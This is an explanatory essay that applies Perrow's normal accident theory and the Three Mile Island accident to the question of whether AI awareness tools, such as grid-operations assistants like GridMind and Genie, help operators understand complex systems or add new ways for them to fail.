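# Whether AI situational-awareness tools can make complex interactions comprehensible

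## When operators cannot follow what a system is doing

Power grids, air traffic control and process plants (refineries, chemical works, nuclear power stations) are systems that a few people run from a control room. These operators rarely see the machinery itself, so they use readings to work out what condition the system is in and what to do about it. This usually goes well, but some of the worst failures have come when several small faults combined in a way that nobody had foreseen and that the operators could not follow at the time.

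An awareness tool is software that estimates, predicts, ranks or explains the state of a complex system for its operators without controlling it. Control rooms have had such tools for decades, and developers now build them with machine learning. Supporters expect the new tools to show dangerous interactions early enough for someone to act. Critics answer that such a tool is one more opaque part on which the rest of the system depends. Knowing what goes wrong when operators lose track helps in judging between these views, and the best-known account comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow.

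### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that serious accidents are "normal" in some technologies, meaning that the way the system is built makes them possible however hard everyone tries to prevent them, not that they are frequent. These accidents happen when several failures interact unexpectedly. Two properties make a system prone to them.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or do not immediately understand. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry summarizing the theory, lists the features that produce it. Parts sit close together, or share a component whose failure disables several functions at once. Feedback loops connect them, controls act on each other, and instruments give only indirect information about what the operator needs to know. A chemical plant may use waste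 heat from one step to warm an earlier one, so a fault can travel backwards through the process, unlike on an assembly line.

Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack or time to intervene. The process cannot be delayed, its steps must happen in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and spare capacity exists only where designers built it in.

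Complexity and tight coupling are each easier to manage alone. Perrow's example of tight coupling without complexity is a dam. Nobody can stop the water when it fails, but the failure is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so odd interactions are common, but there is time to find a substitute teacher or reverse a decision. When a system has both properties, complexity hides the cause of a problem and tight coupling removes the time to find it. Perrow describes the interactions in such a system as "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". Investigators with a complete log and several months can usually reconstruct what happened, but operators have only that critical period to work it out.

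An awareness tool might make a hidden interaction visible, and might do so sooner, but it adds no slack to the system. Loosening the coupling requires a change to the system or its rules. Perrow cites air traffic control as an example, where separation rules and narrow routes gave a single error more room before it became a collision.

Perrow also argued that these systems place conflicting demands on the organisations that run them. Fast, tightly coupled processes need central control, because only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. Unexpected interactions need decentralised control, because the people close to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of small, strange failures. Perrow thought only massive redesign could resolve this conflict.

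### Three Mile Island, 1979

The theory grew out of one accident. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97 percent of full power when the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's own cooling water, so without that supply the cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. To lower the pressure, a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The safety systems had worked so far, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so the core still needed water.

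At thirteen seconds the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out of the reactor system.

A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's position. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) recounts that when the same valve had failed once before, the control room had no easy way to tell whether it was open, so the plant added the light.

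The crew could check for an open valve by looking at the temperature of the drain pipe below it, which escaping hot water would heat. One plant procedure treated a pipe temperature of 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe normally ran hot. The shift supervisor remembered a reading of about 230°F and put it down to leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. Perrow thinks the operators probably misread the display because the higher figure did not fit what they already believed.

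Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. Engineers now call this an alarm flood, a burst too fast for an operator to read and answer. The operators had no way to silence the trivial alarms and pick out the important ones. The printer that logged the alarms ran up to an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even before the accident. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Eight minutes in, someone noticed that two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed, with a maintenance tag hanging over one of the indicator lights. Faust opened them. The closed valves made no significant difference to the outcome, but they distracted the crew while it was looking for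 the main problem.

The operators had made the decisive mistake earlier, by cutting back the emergency water supply to the reactor. Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure had automatically started pumps that injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, and in their experience a high level there always meant that the whole system was full. No instrument directly measured the water over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that none had seemed necessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators had also been trained to fear "going solid", which means filling the system completely with water, leaving no cushion of steam and making pressure hard to control. So, about four and a half minutes into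 the accident, they reduced the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.

In fact, the reactor was losing coolant, and the pressure had fallen so low that the water in it began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the core and up into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 a.m. and found a combination he had never seen, a very high pressurizer level with low pressure. Both readings were what Perrow calls "correct, but misleading". Water at a given pressure boils at a known temperature, so the pressure and temperature readings on the panel would together have revealed the boiling, but nobody compared them.

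At 6:22 a.m. someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Testimony conflicts on whether a supervisor arriving for the next shift had worked out the problem or the crew had run out of other things to try. The operators did not turn the emergency injection back up for almost another hour, and about half of the core melted. The radiation release was small and had no detectable health effects. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection pumps alone.

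Perrow counts four failures in the accident, three of which had happened before, and argues that the crew could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred alone. The President's Commission named inappropriate operator action as the major factor, but it also called an accident like this "eventually inevitable" given the poor training, procedures and control room. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, a study for the regulator, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) traced the human errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures and training. Perrow quotes this passage with approval.

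Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, disagrees with Perrow about the accident central to Perrow's theory. Hopkins explains it by management failures, especially failures to pass on information, and there is good evidence for this. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection. No harm followed, because the plant was at 9 percent power and its crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged that other plants be warned, and an engineer at another utility described the same problem in a separate analysis. Neither warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

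Perrow knew about these memos but drew a different lesson from them. American plants were then sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and people could identify the two or three that mattered only in hindsight. A warning also helps only if the crew knows which kind of accident it is facing. After 1979 the industry issued new instructions on injection, but they proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months later, and the experts revised them back towards the old ones.

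Hopkins argues more broadly in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and cover only a very small category of accidents. Perrow concedes part of this, since he does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents. If Hopkins is right, engineers had already described the interaction and an awareness tool could have looked for it, whereas Perrow's view implies that the next accident will be a combination no one has recorded. Three Mile Island partly supports both views, because engineers had written the sequence down in advance, yet the crew could not tell from the panel that they were in it.

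### Two meanings of "comprehensible"

Psychologists and engineers describe what the crew lacked as situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) breaks Mica Endsley's standard 1988 definition into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. The Three Mile Island crew perceived the pressurizer level and the pressure correctly, though they were wrong about the valve. They failed at comprehension, taking a high level to mean plenty of water. Their projection was wrong as a result, and they guarded against overfilling the system while the core was drying out.

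The levels leave the word "comprehensible" ambiguous, because people use it both for correctly forecasting what will happen and for understanding why. A tool can supply one without the other. A model trained on years of grid data might predict that the voltage in a district will collapse within fifteen minutes, and be right most of the time, without identifying a cause. Conversely, an engineer may understand that a loaded power line heats up and sags but be unable to say when a particular line will touch a tree.

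A forecast is enough when the response is fixed in advance, such as shutting down or evacuating, but usually not when the operator has to choose between actions. A forecast learned from past data predicts what will happen if people keep acting as they did in that data, and the operator is about to do something else. To choose well, the operator needs some idea of what causes what. At 4:10 that morning, a reliable prediction that the core would be uncovered by six o'clock would have undermined the crew's belief that they had too much water, but it would not have led them to the valve.

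Endsley makes a related distinction for AI systems in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*. Awareness in the moment depends on displays of the current and upcoming state. Explanations of an AI system's output mostly cover what has already happened, and they help build the operator's mental model, the understanding of how the system behaves that a person brings to the next event. On this view, much of an explanation's value comes before an emergency starts.

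A system is fully comprehensible when its operators can tell, early enough to act, what state it is in, why it is in that state, and what their next action will do. This is a demanding standard, and a tool may meet only part of it.

### From sensor to decision

Information passes from the equipment to the operator through a chain of steps, which is most explicit in a power grid. Sensors measure voltages, power flows and switch positions. Telemetry carries the measurements to the control centre, typically every few seconds. Some arrive late or wrong, and many points on the network have no sensor. State estimation fills the gaps by combining these incomplete, noisy measurements with a model of the network to compute the most likely condition of the whole network.

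Contingency analysis uses that estimate to simulate losing lines, generators and other parts one at a time, checking whether the rest of the grid would stay within its operating limits. A grid that can lose any single major element without breaching those limits is N-1 secure, where N is the number of elements in service. A display then shows the results to an operator, who decides what to do.

The accidents that interested Perrow involve combinations of failures, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to simulate them all. For a network of 1,000 elements, the N-1 test requires simulating 1,000 single losses. The same network has 499,500 possible pairs of losses and about 166 million possible triples.

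In air traffic control, software uses radar and transponder data to track each flight and project its path, and the aim is to identify flights that will come too close to each other. Many process plants have no state estimator for the plant as a whole, so operators have to work out its state in their heads from individual readings and alarms. The crew at Three Mile Island did this with a level reading, a pressure reading and an indicator light.

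A system operator in a grid control room can redirect flows, order generators up or down, and, as a last resort, cut customers off. An overloaded line may leave the operator minutes or hours to act, though North American rules allow at most 30 minutes to correct the most dangerous kind of overload. Once lines begin tripping one another, only automatic equipment is fast enough. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes failures at both speeds. Three major lines in Ohio failed over about 36 minutes, and at the end the north-eastern grid broke into separate islands in under two minutes.

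An air traffic controller manages one block of airspace, often with a colleague who plans perhaps ten or twenty minutes ahead. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get 15 nautical miles closer every minute. If they are 40 miles apart at the same height, the controller has a little over two minutes before they breach the usual five-mile minimum separation, and the pilots need part of that time to hear the instruction and turn.

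In a process plant, a panel operator watches the screens while field operators go out to the valves and pumps. A slow drift in temperature or composition can leave them hours to respond. Designers partly determine how fast an emergency develops. According to Perrow, the steam generators in the Three Mile Island design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other builders' designs. Even so, the crew there had time to reverse their worst decision, which was to turn down the injection pumps four and a half minutes into the accident. For more than an hour and a half afterwards, turning the pumps back up would probably have saved the core.

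## The case that AI tools can show interactions in time

The crew at Three Mile Island had the time and most of the readings it needed, but nobody put the readings together. Optimists about AI tools think software could do this in many emergencies. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Complexity is relative to the observer. An interaction that baffles one control room may be obvious in another that can compute and display more.
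2. Many large accidents gave warning signs for minutes or hours.
3. Software can search combinations of failures that no person could work through.
4. A tool that only advises need not add a path by which failures spread.

If all four hold, AI tools can make some dangerous interactions comprehensible in time, without making the system any more fragile.

US laboratories and grid operators make parts of this argument. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists "reducing blackouts and brownouts" among the technology's opportunities. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) runs the grid for about 80 percent of the state. Its head of grid operations, Phipps, argues in *Control Center improvement & modernization are well underway* that the operator's tools have to keep pace with a more complex grid. Its technology chief,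 Khaled Abdul-Rahman, said in an announcement by the software company OATI that better situational awareness and more free time "can make a real difference for our operators".

### How far the premises hold

Perrow's own definition supports the idea that complexity is relative, because what operators can see and quickly understand depends partly on their equipment. At Three Mile Island, a simple program could have compared pressure with temperature every second and alerted operators that the water was boiling. Such programs work less well for connections that nobody has put into a model. US Department of Energy officials think AI can help there too. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), they say it is helping to find grid vulnerabilities and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

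The premise about warning time is true only of the early stages of the two accidents described so far. An adviser could have helped while the Ohio lines were failing in 2003, but not once the grid began to break apart.

Faster computers help with search, but they won't make it practical to test every larger combination of losses on a network. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, lists running 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes as a task for the National Laboratory of the Rockies' assistant. At that pace, testing the loss of each element in a 1,000-element network would take half an hour. Testing every pair would take more than ten days, and every triple more than nine years.

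An optimist can reply that the tool doesn't need to search all 166 million combinations of three failures among 1,000 elements. After one line fails, it can simulate the loss of each of the 999 remaining elements from the new state, then do the same after the next failure. Following a sequence of three failures this way takes about 3,000 simulations. This seems right if each round finishes before the next failure and the state estimate is correct. But ordinary contingency analysis can already be rerun this way, so AI would have to contribute something else, such as speed (perhaps through learned state estimators), a better choice of cases, or explanations that operators can understand quickly.

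### How a language-model assistant works

GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is mainly an attempt at explanation. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such models can invent plausible numbers, so GridMind leaves the arithmetic to conventional solvers, which are programs that calculate power flows from the physics of the network. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, describe a loop that runs roughly as follows when a user asks which single failures would do the most damage:

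1. The language model works out what the user wants and which network the question concerns.
2. It plans the calculation and picks a solver. One software agent handles the cheapest safe schedule for the generators, and another handles contingency analysis.
3. The solver removes each line or transformer in turn and recalculates the flows and voltages.
4. The software checks whether the calculation reached a solution, whether supply balances demand, and whether anything exceeds its limits. If a check fails, it can change the solver's settings, try another method or ask the user.
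5. The language model explains the results in plain language. Each number comes from a stored solver output, so an engineer can trace it.

The user can then ask a follow-up, such as what happens if demand rises at one point, and GridMind recalculates from its saved state. This is directly relevant to operators, who need to know what their next action will do.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on standard research networks with 14 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They used six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the 118-bus network, each model succeeded at the scheduling problem in all five of its runs.

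They also asked each model for the five most critical lines on that network. There was no reference answer, so Jin and colleagues could only compare the models with one another. The models took between 25 and 93 seconds. Five listed the same lines and a worst overload of 137 percent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported 165 percent. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found stress that the others missed. Either the other five missed the worst overload, or GPT-5 Mini gave a wrong answer despite having a trusted solver. A solver can keep the arithmetic correct, but the language model still chooses what to calculate and how to interpret the result.

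The sample sessions that Jin and colleagues published raise a more basic doubt. In one, the solver's schedule supplied 3,868 megawatts to a network with 4,242 megawatts of demand. Generation has to cover demand plus losses, so about 9 percent of the power was unaccounted for. GridMind correctly flagged the gap and told the user to investigate. In the next session it noted the same gap but still analysed all 186 single outages and recommended new voltage-support equipment. It found no overloaded line in any of those outages, which is hard to reconcile with the 137 percent overload on the same test network unless the settings differed.

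In *GridMind*, a feature article from Argonne National Laboratory, co-author Kibaek Kim says that trusted tools produce all numerical results and recommendations and verify them before the user sees them. That looks right for the numbers but too strong for the recommendations. None of the contingency agent's four tools calculates where to install equipment, so that advice was the language model's interpretation.

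The tests also left out most of what makes an emergency hard. No operators took part, although operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT have used a different advice tool, GridOptions. The networks were fixed research cases without live, late or faulty measurements. The contingency tests covered single failures, not the combinations that concerned Perrow. The article calls GridMind a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators, but Jin and colleagues' phrase "early prototype" fits the evidence better.

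Similar assistants have done well on prepared questions. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system despite its name, assesses whether a new plant or large customer can connect to the grid. It adds a check of the finished answer against the solver's output, and it passed 49 of 56 test scenarios. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports correct database queries for all 64 test questions about heat and cold events. Those questions followed two set patterns, and the team says that more varied wording needs further study. Operators facing a new situation will probably word their questions in ways the developers did not prepare for.

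### What is in use, on trial or planned

California ISO has the clearest case of live use. Its tool, Genie, reviews outage requests, in which companies ask to take a generator or line out of service, usually for maintenance. In July 2025 Genie was still in a pilot, and staff were testing its agents one at a time. One agent picked out keywords in requests and flagged discrepancies, and another looked for similar past outages. "We're not really doing predictions here," Abhimanyu Thakur, a vice president at OATI, which built Genie, said in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

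By mid-2026 Genie was in production. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that California ISO, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day and has about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes around 40 staff hours. Each night Genie reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. It gives reviewers a report with the evidence behind each recommendation, and they make the final decision. Another agent monitors critical outages as conditions change, and a new display shows how much spare generating capacity each area has.

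This is useful evidence for the optimists, because many dangerous combinations begin with a planned outage. Three thousand active outages form about 4.5 million pairs, and staff who find a bad pair the night before can postpone one of the outages. But Khuhro lists nightly checks of modelling, market effects, past outages and keywords, and doesn't describe a search through the pairs. Khuhro is also a senior vice president at OATI. The published results measure speed and don't include the rate of missed hazards or the number of emergencies avoided. When a conference audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI outputs with classical methods and keeping people in the loop. Reviewers will catch a miss only if they still look closely at requests that Genie has not flagged.

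Tools for emergencies are less advanced. Choi, Jain and colleagues introduced eGridGPT as an "innovative concept" for assisting system operators (*eGridGPT*, 2024). It combines a language model with a digital twin, a model of a particular network that engineers keep up to date with the network's data. NREL (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) expected digital twins to help verify the AI's answers. In April 2025, Choi still labelled eGridGPT a proof of concept in the slides *AVEVA PI System + AI*.

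The laboratory has since built an alarm tool called SEA-IT on top of it, for floods of around 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. In Kroposki's example, the tool groups the alarms and shows the operator a series of yes-or-no questions. It reports that measurements from several substations have stopped and offers to restart the data link. It reports overloaded lines and offers to rerun the power-flow calculation, then reports falling frequency and offers to change the generators' output. Finally, it warns that a power shortage is possible within two hours and opens the relevant procedure.

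A display like this might have helped the Three Mile Island crew sort its alarms, but neither Kroposki nor Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, reports a trial in a live emergency. The hurdles Choi lists include "extreme or edge cases" absent from the AI's training and a shortage of training data caused by confidentiality agreements. The first is serious because operators most need help with unfamiliar combinations. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a similar alarm assistant, aLLarMa, as a free demonstration.

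The tools from the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI, are mostly still to come. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's cohort at 297 projects across all fields. Some concern the grid. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the programme is funding tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. One award went to Arizona State University to develop a scenario-planning tool (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). The department selected that project only in July 2026, so it shows what the government hopes for but is not yet evidence that the tool works.

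### Whether advice adds coupling

The premise that a tool adds no coupling if it only gives advice is most plausible on the day a control room installs it. The tool is not connected to the switches, so its failure cannot trip a line. If its screen goes blank, the operators work as they did the day before.

Bad advice can still affect the equipment if an operator follows it. At the panel Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who is developing such tools, warned that stale or poorly managed data could lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. Leaving the decision to a human helps if the operator has the time and information to disagree, but an operator asked a yes-or-no question during an alarm flood may have little of either.

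The premise fails once people arrange their work around the advice. Suppose California ISO came to trust Genie's nightly reports and moved half of its outage reviewers to other jobs. A software fault would then leave too few people to review the next day's requests, and the operator would have to delay maintenance or approve outages without a proper check. A grid company would face a similar problem if it reduced its operating margins by loading its lines more heavily because it expected the tool to warn of trouble. In both cases, losing the tool would disrupt the system even though the tool only advises.

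Control rooms already depend on older software. California ISO's *Decision on energy management system upgrade project* (2025) calls the energy management system, which combines monitoring, decision support and control, a "mission-critical tool". Regulators have begun to worry about dependence on AI tools as well. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports on a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cites the risk of a "growing dependency". Dependence is harder to manage when nobody can trace the advice afterwards. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

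Whether a tool adds coupling therefore depends on how the control room uses it. A utility can test this by switching the tool off for a supervised shift and seeing whether the control room needs more staff or has to run the grid more cautiously.

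## The case that the tool becomes one more part that can fail

Sceptics think the problems start before anyone depends on a tool. They start from Perrow's claim that safety equipment is part of the system it protects, so each new device adds its own faults and its own ways of affecting the rest of the system.

### Safety devices that caused accidents

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, to discuss common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several parts that should have backed each other up. Engineers usually responded by adding components, and Hagen concluded that this extra complexity was the main source of the failures.

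Perrow describes how a short circuit in a safety device drained a Ranger probe's power supply before the probe reached the moon. At Chernobyl, according to the publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac, Marais and Leveson describe a similar case at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

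The example closest to an awareness tool is a false alarm in June 1980 at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. NORAD's equipment constantly sent a test message to military command posts to confirm that the line was working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent computer chip failed, a zero became a two, which turned the test message into a false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD recognised the alarm as false within minutes because its satellites and radars showed no launches. But its headquarters had no display of what the equipment was sending, so nobody there could see the error.

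Perrow, in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, generalises that safety measures added after the original design are "disproportionately the source of accidents". If so, most AI awareness tools carry this risk, because they are added to control rooms that have run for decades.

These examples are weak evidence because nobody has compared them with the accidents that safety devices prevented. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy (duplicate or backup equipment) but object that he treats it as the only engineering remedy. Their alternatives include monitoring, which is what an awareness tool does. Three Mile Island also counts against a general rule against adding safety devices. Perrow reports that an official at the reactor's manufacturer was reluctant to encourage an indicator for the water level in the core because it would increase other problems.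 It might have, but this was the reading the crew most needed. Sceptics therefore need reasons to expect trouble from AI tools in particular.

### How the argument applies to AI tools

People who make this case give four reasons. The tool adds software and data links that can fail to the control room. Many control rooms may share a model, a vendor or a source of data, and so make the same mistake. People who trust the tool stop collecting the evidence that would expose its errors. When something goes wrong, the operators have to work out what the tool is doing as well as what the plant is doing.

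In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) describes companies connecting well-tested industrial control systems to much less reliable office programs because managers wanted the data. Few people understood both kinds of system, and one expert roughly estimated that the United States had 100 who did. An AI tool may need similar connections, for example to weather forecasts and maintenance records.

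Perrow suggested that a software failure might kill 1,000 people or more within perhaps five or ten years. He also acknowledged that risky systems had so far proved robust even though faulty software was everywhere. The ten years ended in 2021 with no known failure on that scale.

Shared errors weaken the checks that control rooms can make on one another. Suppose two neighbouring grid operators both watch the lines between them, and each has a tool that misses one dangerous condition in 100. If the tools fail independently, both miss the same condition about once in 10,000 cases. If they run the same model on the same data, they may both miss it once in 100, in which case the second tool adds almost no protection even though it appears to be an independent check.

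Perrow described the "monoculture" problem, in which many users share the flaws of the same software, when Microsoft supplied about 90 percent of operating systems. He explained that it had not caused more damage because users ran that software on different networks, with different servers and protections. Similar differences may limit the failures that AI tools share. Two control rooms with the same language model but separate models of their grids would share the language model's mistakes in interpreting a question, but not a wrong line rating that an engineer had typed into one of the grid models.

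The claim that people stop collecting evidence is the most worrying of the four. NORAD could reject the false alarm because it could still check its satellites and radars. If a tool merges every source into one picture, and the company no longer pays anyone to look at the sources separately, an error in the picture may go unchallenged.

*Complexity for complexity* (Ale and Slater, 2023) describes what can happen without such checks. The Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to detect fraud in childcare allowances, and let it choose its own indicators. The program linked fraud most strongly to low-income single parents of colour, and the office wrongly stopped payments to about 30,000 people. The office had ignored a consultant's advice to monitor the program continuously. This is only indirect evidence about control rooms, because the office failed to start a check, whereas the sceptics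 predict that operators will give up checks they already make.

Ale and Slater also argue that the problem of understanding shifts from the plant to the tool. People build models because the real system is too hard to understand. But the more closely a model resembles the system, the harder it is to understand, until its users may need a second, simpler model to explain the first. Using AI to extract the data adds to the difficulty. They compare the AI to one more expert whose estimates somebody has to judge, but "without any professional credentials".

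A tool might warn a grid operator that a line is about to overload while the meters look normal. Either the tool has correctly predicted a danger that the meters don't yet show, or one of its data feeds has failed. The operator now has to diagnose both the grid and the tool, with no extra time. This is a real problem, but its severity depends on whether the operator can check the warning another way. If the tool predicts that losing one line will overload another, the operator can confirm it with a standard power-flow calculation, even without knowing how the tool works. The operator has little to check if the tool gives only a risk score.

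### Unforeseen combinations and missing parts

The most fundamental objection would apply even to a tool that worked as designed. Designers cannot program it to look for an interaction nobody has anticipated, and training data from past operation probably won't contain one either. The tool would then be least useful in normal accidents, and a reassuring display might make the crew slower to suspect trouble.

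The reply is that a simulation can produce interactions its designers never considered. For example, a town might use 100 megawatts, with 40 coming from a local generator and 60 from two identical power lines that share the load equally. Each line can carry up to 60 megawatts.

If one line fails, the other carries 60 megawatts and stays within its limit. If the generator fails, the lines carry 50 megawatts each, so the supply is N-1 secure. But if a line and the generator fail together, the remaining line has to carry 100 megawatts. Even if an engineer has never thought about that pair, a simulation will find it as long as it includes the generator, the lines and the physics of power flow.

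Ale and Slater accept a version of this reply. A model can run faster than real time, so a rare failure may appear in the model before it happens in the world, which they call "hindsight before the fact". They add that safe systems hardly ever fail, so an accurate model of one will hardly ever fail either. Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 years and the model runs 1,000 times faster than real time. One computer would need ten years, on average, to simulate one accident. A hundred computers would need about five weeks, and engineers can shorten the search further by starting from a state in which something has already failed. For known parts, then, the difficulty is mostly getting enough computing power.

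If the model leaves something out, more computing won't correct the error. Suppose the pump that cools the town's generator gets its electricity from the first line, and nobody has recorded this. When that line fails, the pump stops, the generator shuts down, and the second line has to carry 100 megawatts instead of the 60 the simulation predicts. Even if the simulation tested every combination of failures, it would still get this one wrong, because the model has no link between the line and the pump.

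Perrow describes a real accident of this kind. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and oil leaked from a torn tank into the pump room. The heat there thinned the oil, which seeped around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed the ship to move oil between those rooms, so a model based on its plans would probably have left out that path.

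A model can also include the right part but misrepresent how it behaves. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) discusses an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels so that a tear would stop early, and had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Laboratory tests and decades of experience suggested that no crack could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between inspections. But many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a belief that was well founded but false. A digital twin built on the best knowledge of the time would probably have shown the aircraft to be safe.

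Downer contrasts such accidents with normal accidents, which combine familiar faults and rarely teach engineers anything new about the parts. If that is right, simulation should be more useful against normal accidents than Perrow's theory suggests, because engineers already know how each part can fail. The tanker case complicates this, because its parts were familiar but the way one fault could affect another was not. A tool could find some normal accidents in advance, but only where its model includes the ways their faults affect one another.

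Engineers can sometimes discover a missing path before it does harm. Suppose the first line fails on a quiet night, when the town uses only 50 megawatts. The generator should go on supplying 40, so the simulation predicts 10 megawatts on the second line. But the pump has stopped and the generator is down, so the second line carries all 50. This is safe, but it leaves a residual, the difference between the measurement and the prediction, of 40 megawatts. Anyone who asks why the generator stopped when the line failed can find the pump and correct the model before a busier day. The worry about lost checks matters so much because the best remedy for an incomplete model is for people to keep comparing it with the plant.

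### Whether anyone acts on the warning

Even a correct and understandable warning may change nothing. Ale and Slater write that in almost every accident report they know of, people had identified and reported the danger beforehand, but others had dismissed it. Flammable cladding spread the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London, and similar fires had occurred as far back as 1973. The Boeing 737 Max was vulnerable to a single point of failure, and two crashes killed 346 people. In these cases, Ale and Slater say, senior managers knew that the design broke basic engineering principles but put short-term profit first. They question whether organisations that will not remove obvious dangers would act on subtler ones identified by a more elaborate model.

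This complaint is closer to Hopkins's than to Perrow's, because it concerns accidents that somebody foresaw. Both complaints can be reasons to doubt AI tools, but they can't both explain the same accident.

Ale and Slater warn against counting the errors that led to accidents without counting how often the same errors were harmless, but their own list of ignored warnings leaves out the warnings that people heeded, which usually don't produce an accident report. Most of their cases also involve managers who had months or years to decide. By contrast, a grid operator who learns that a line is overloaded has the authority to act and a procedure to follow. The argument therefore seems stronger against planning tools, whose advice may cost a company money, than against live alerts.

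Live alerts can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose one day in 1,000 is dangerous, and a tool detects 99 percent of dangerous days but also raises an alarm on 2 percent of safe ones. Over 1,000 days it will give about 20 false alarms and one real one, so operators would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. Perrow similarly worried that linking nuclear plants to spread warnings faster would "drown them all in signals".

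### New York's inquiry

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. The order only opened an inquiry, though *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. The regulators raised the "growing dependency" as a concern before they had any lists to examine, so it is not yet a finding.

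The order covers systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it includes tools that only advise. Utility Dive reports that the commission worries about invented answers, wrong settings and "functional brittleness", and will compare each utility's safeguards with accepted standards for managing AI. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

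Most of the uses that have drawn attention so far are outside the control room. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The lists may help in judging the risk of shared errors by showing whether several utilities rely on the same product, but they will not show whether a control room could manage without its tool.

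## The case that the design of the tool decides

Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, think a tool should be judged together with its operator. In their view, comprehension is a property of the two combined, so the same algorithm can make a system easier to understand in one control room and harder in another.

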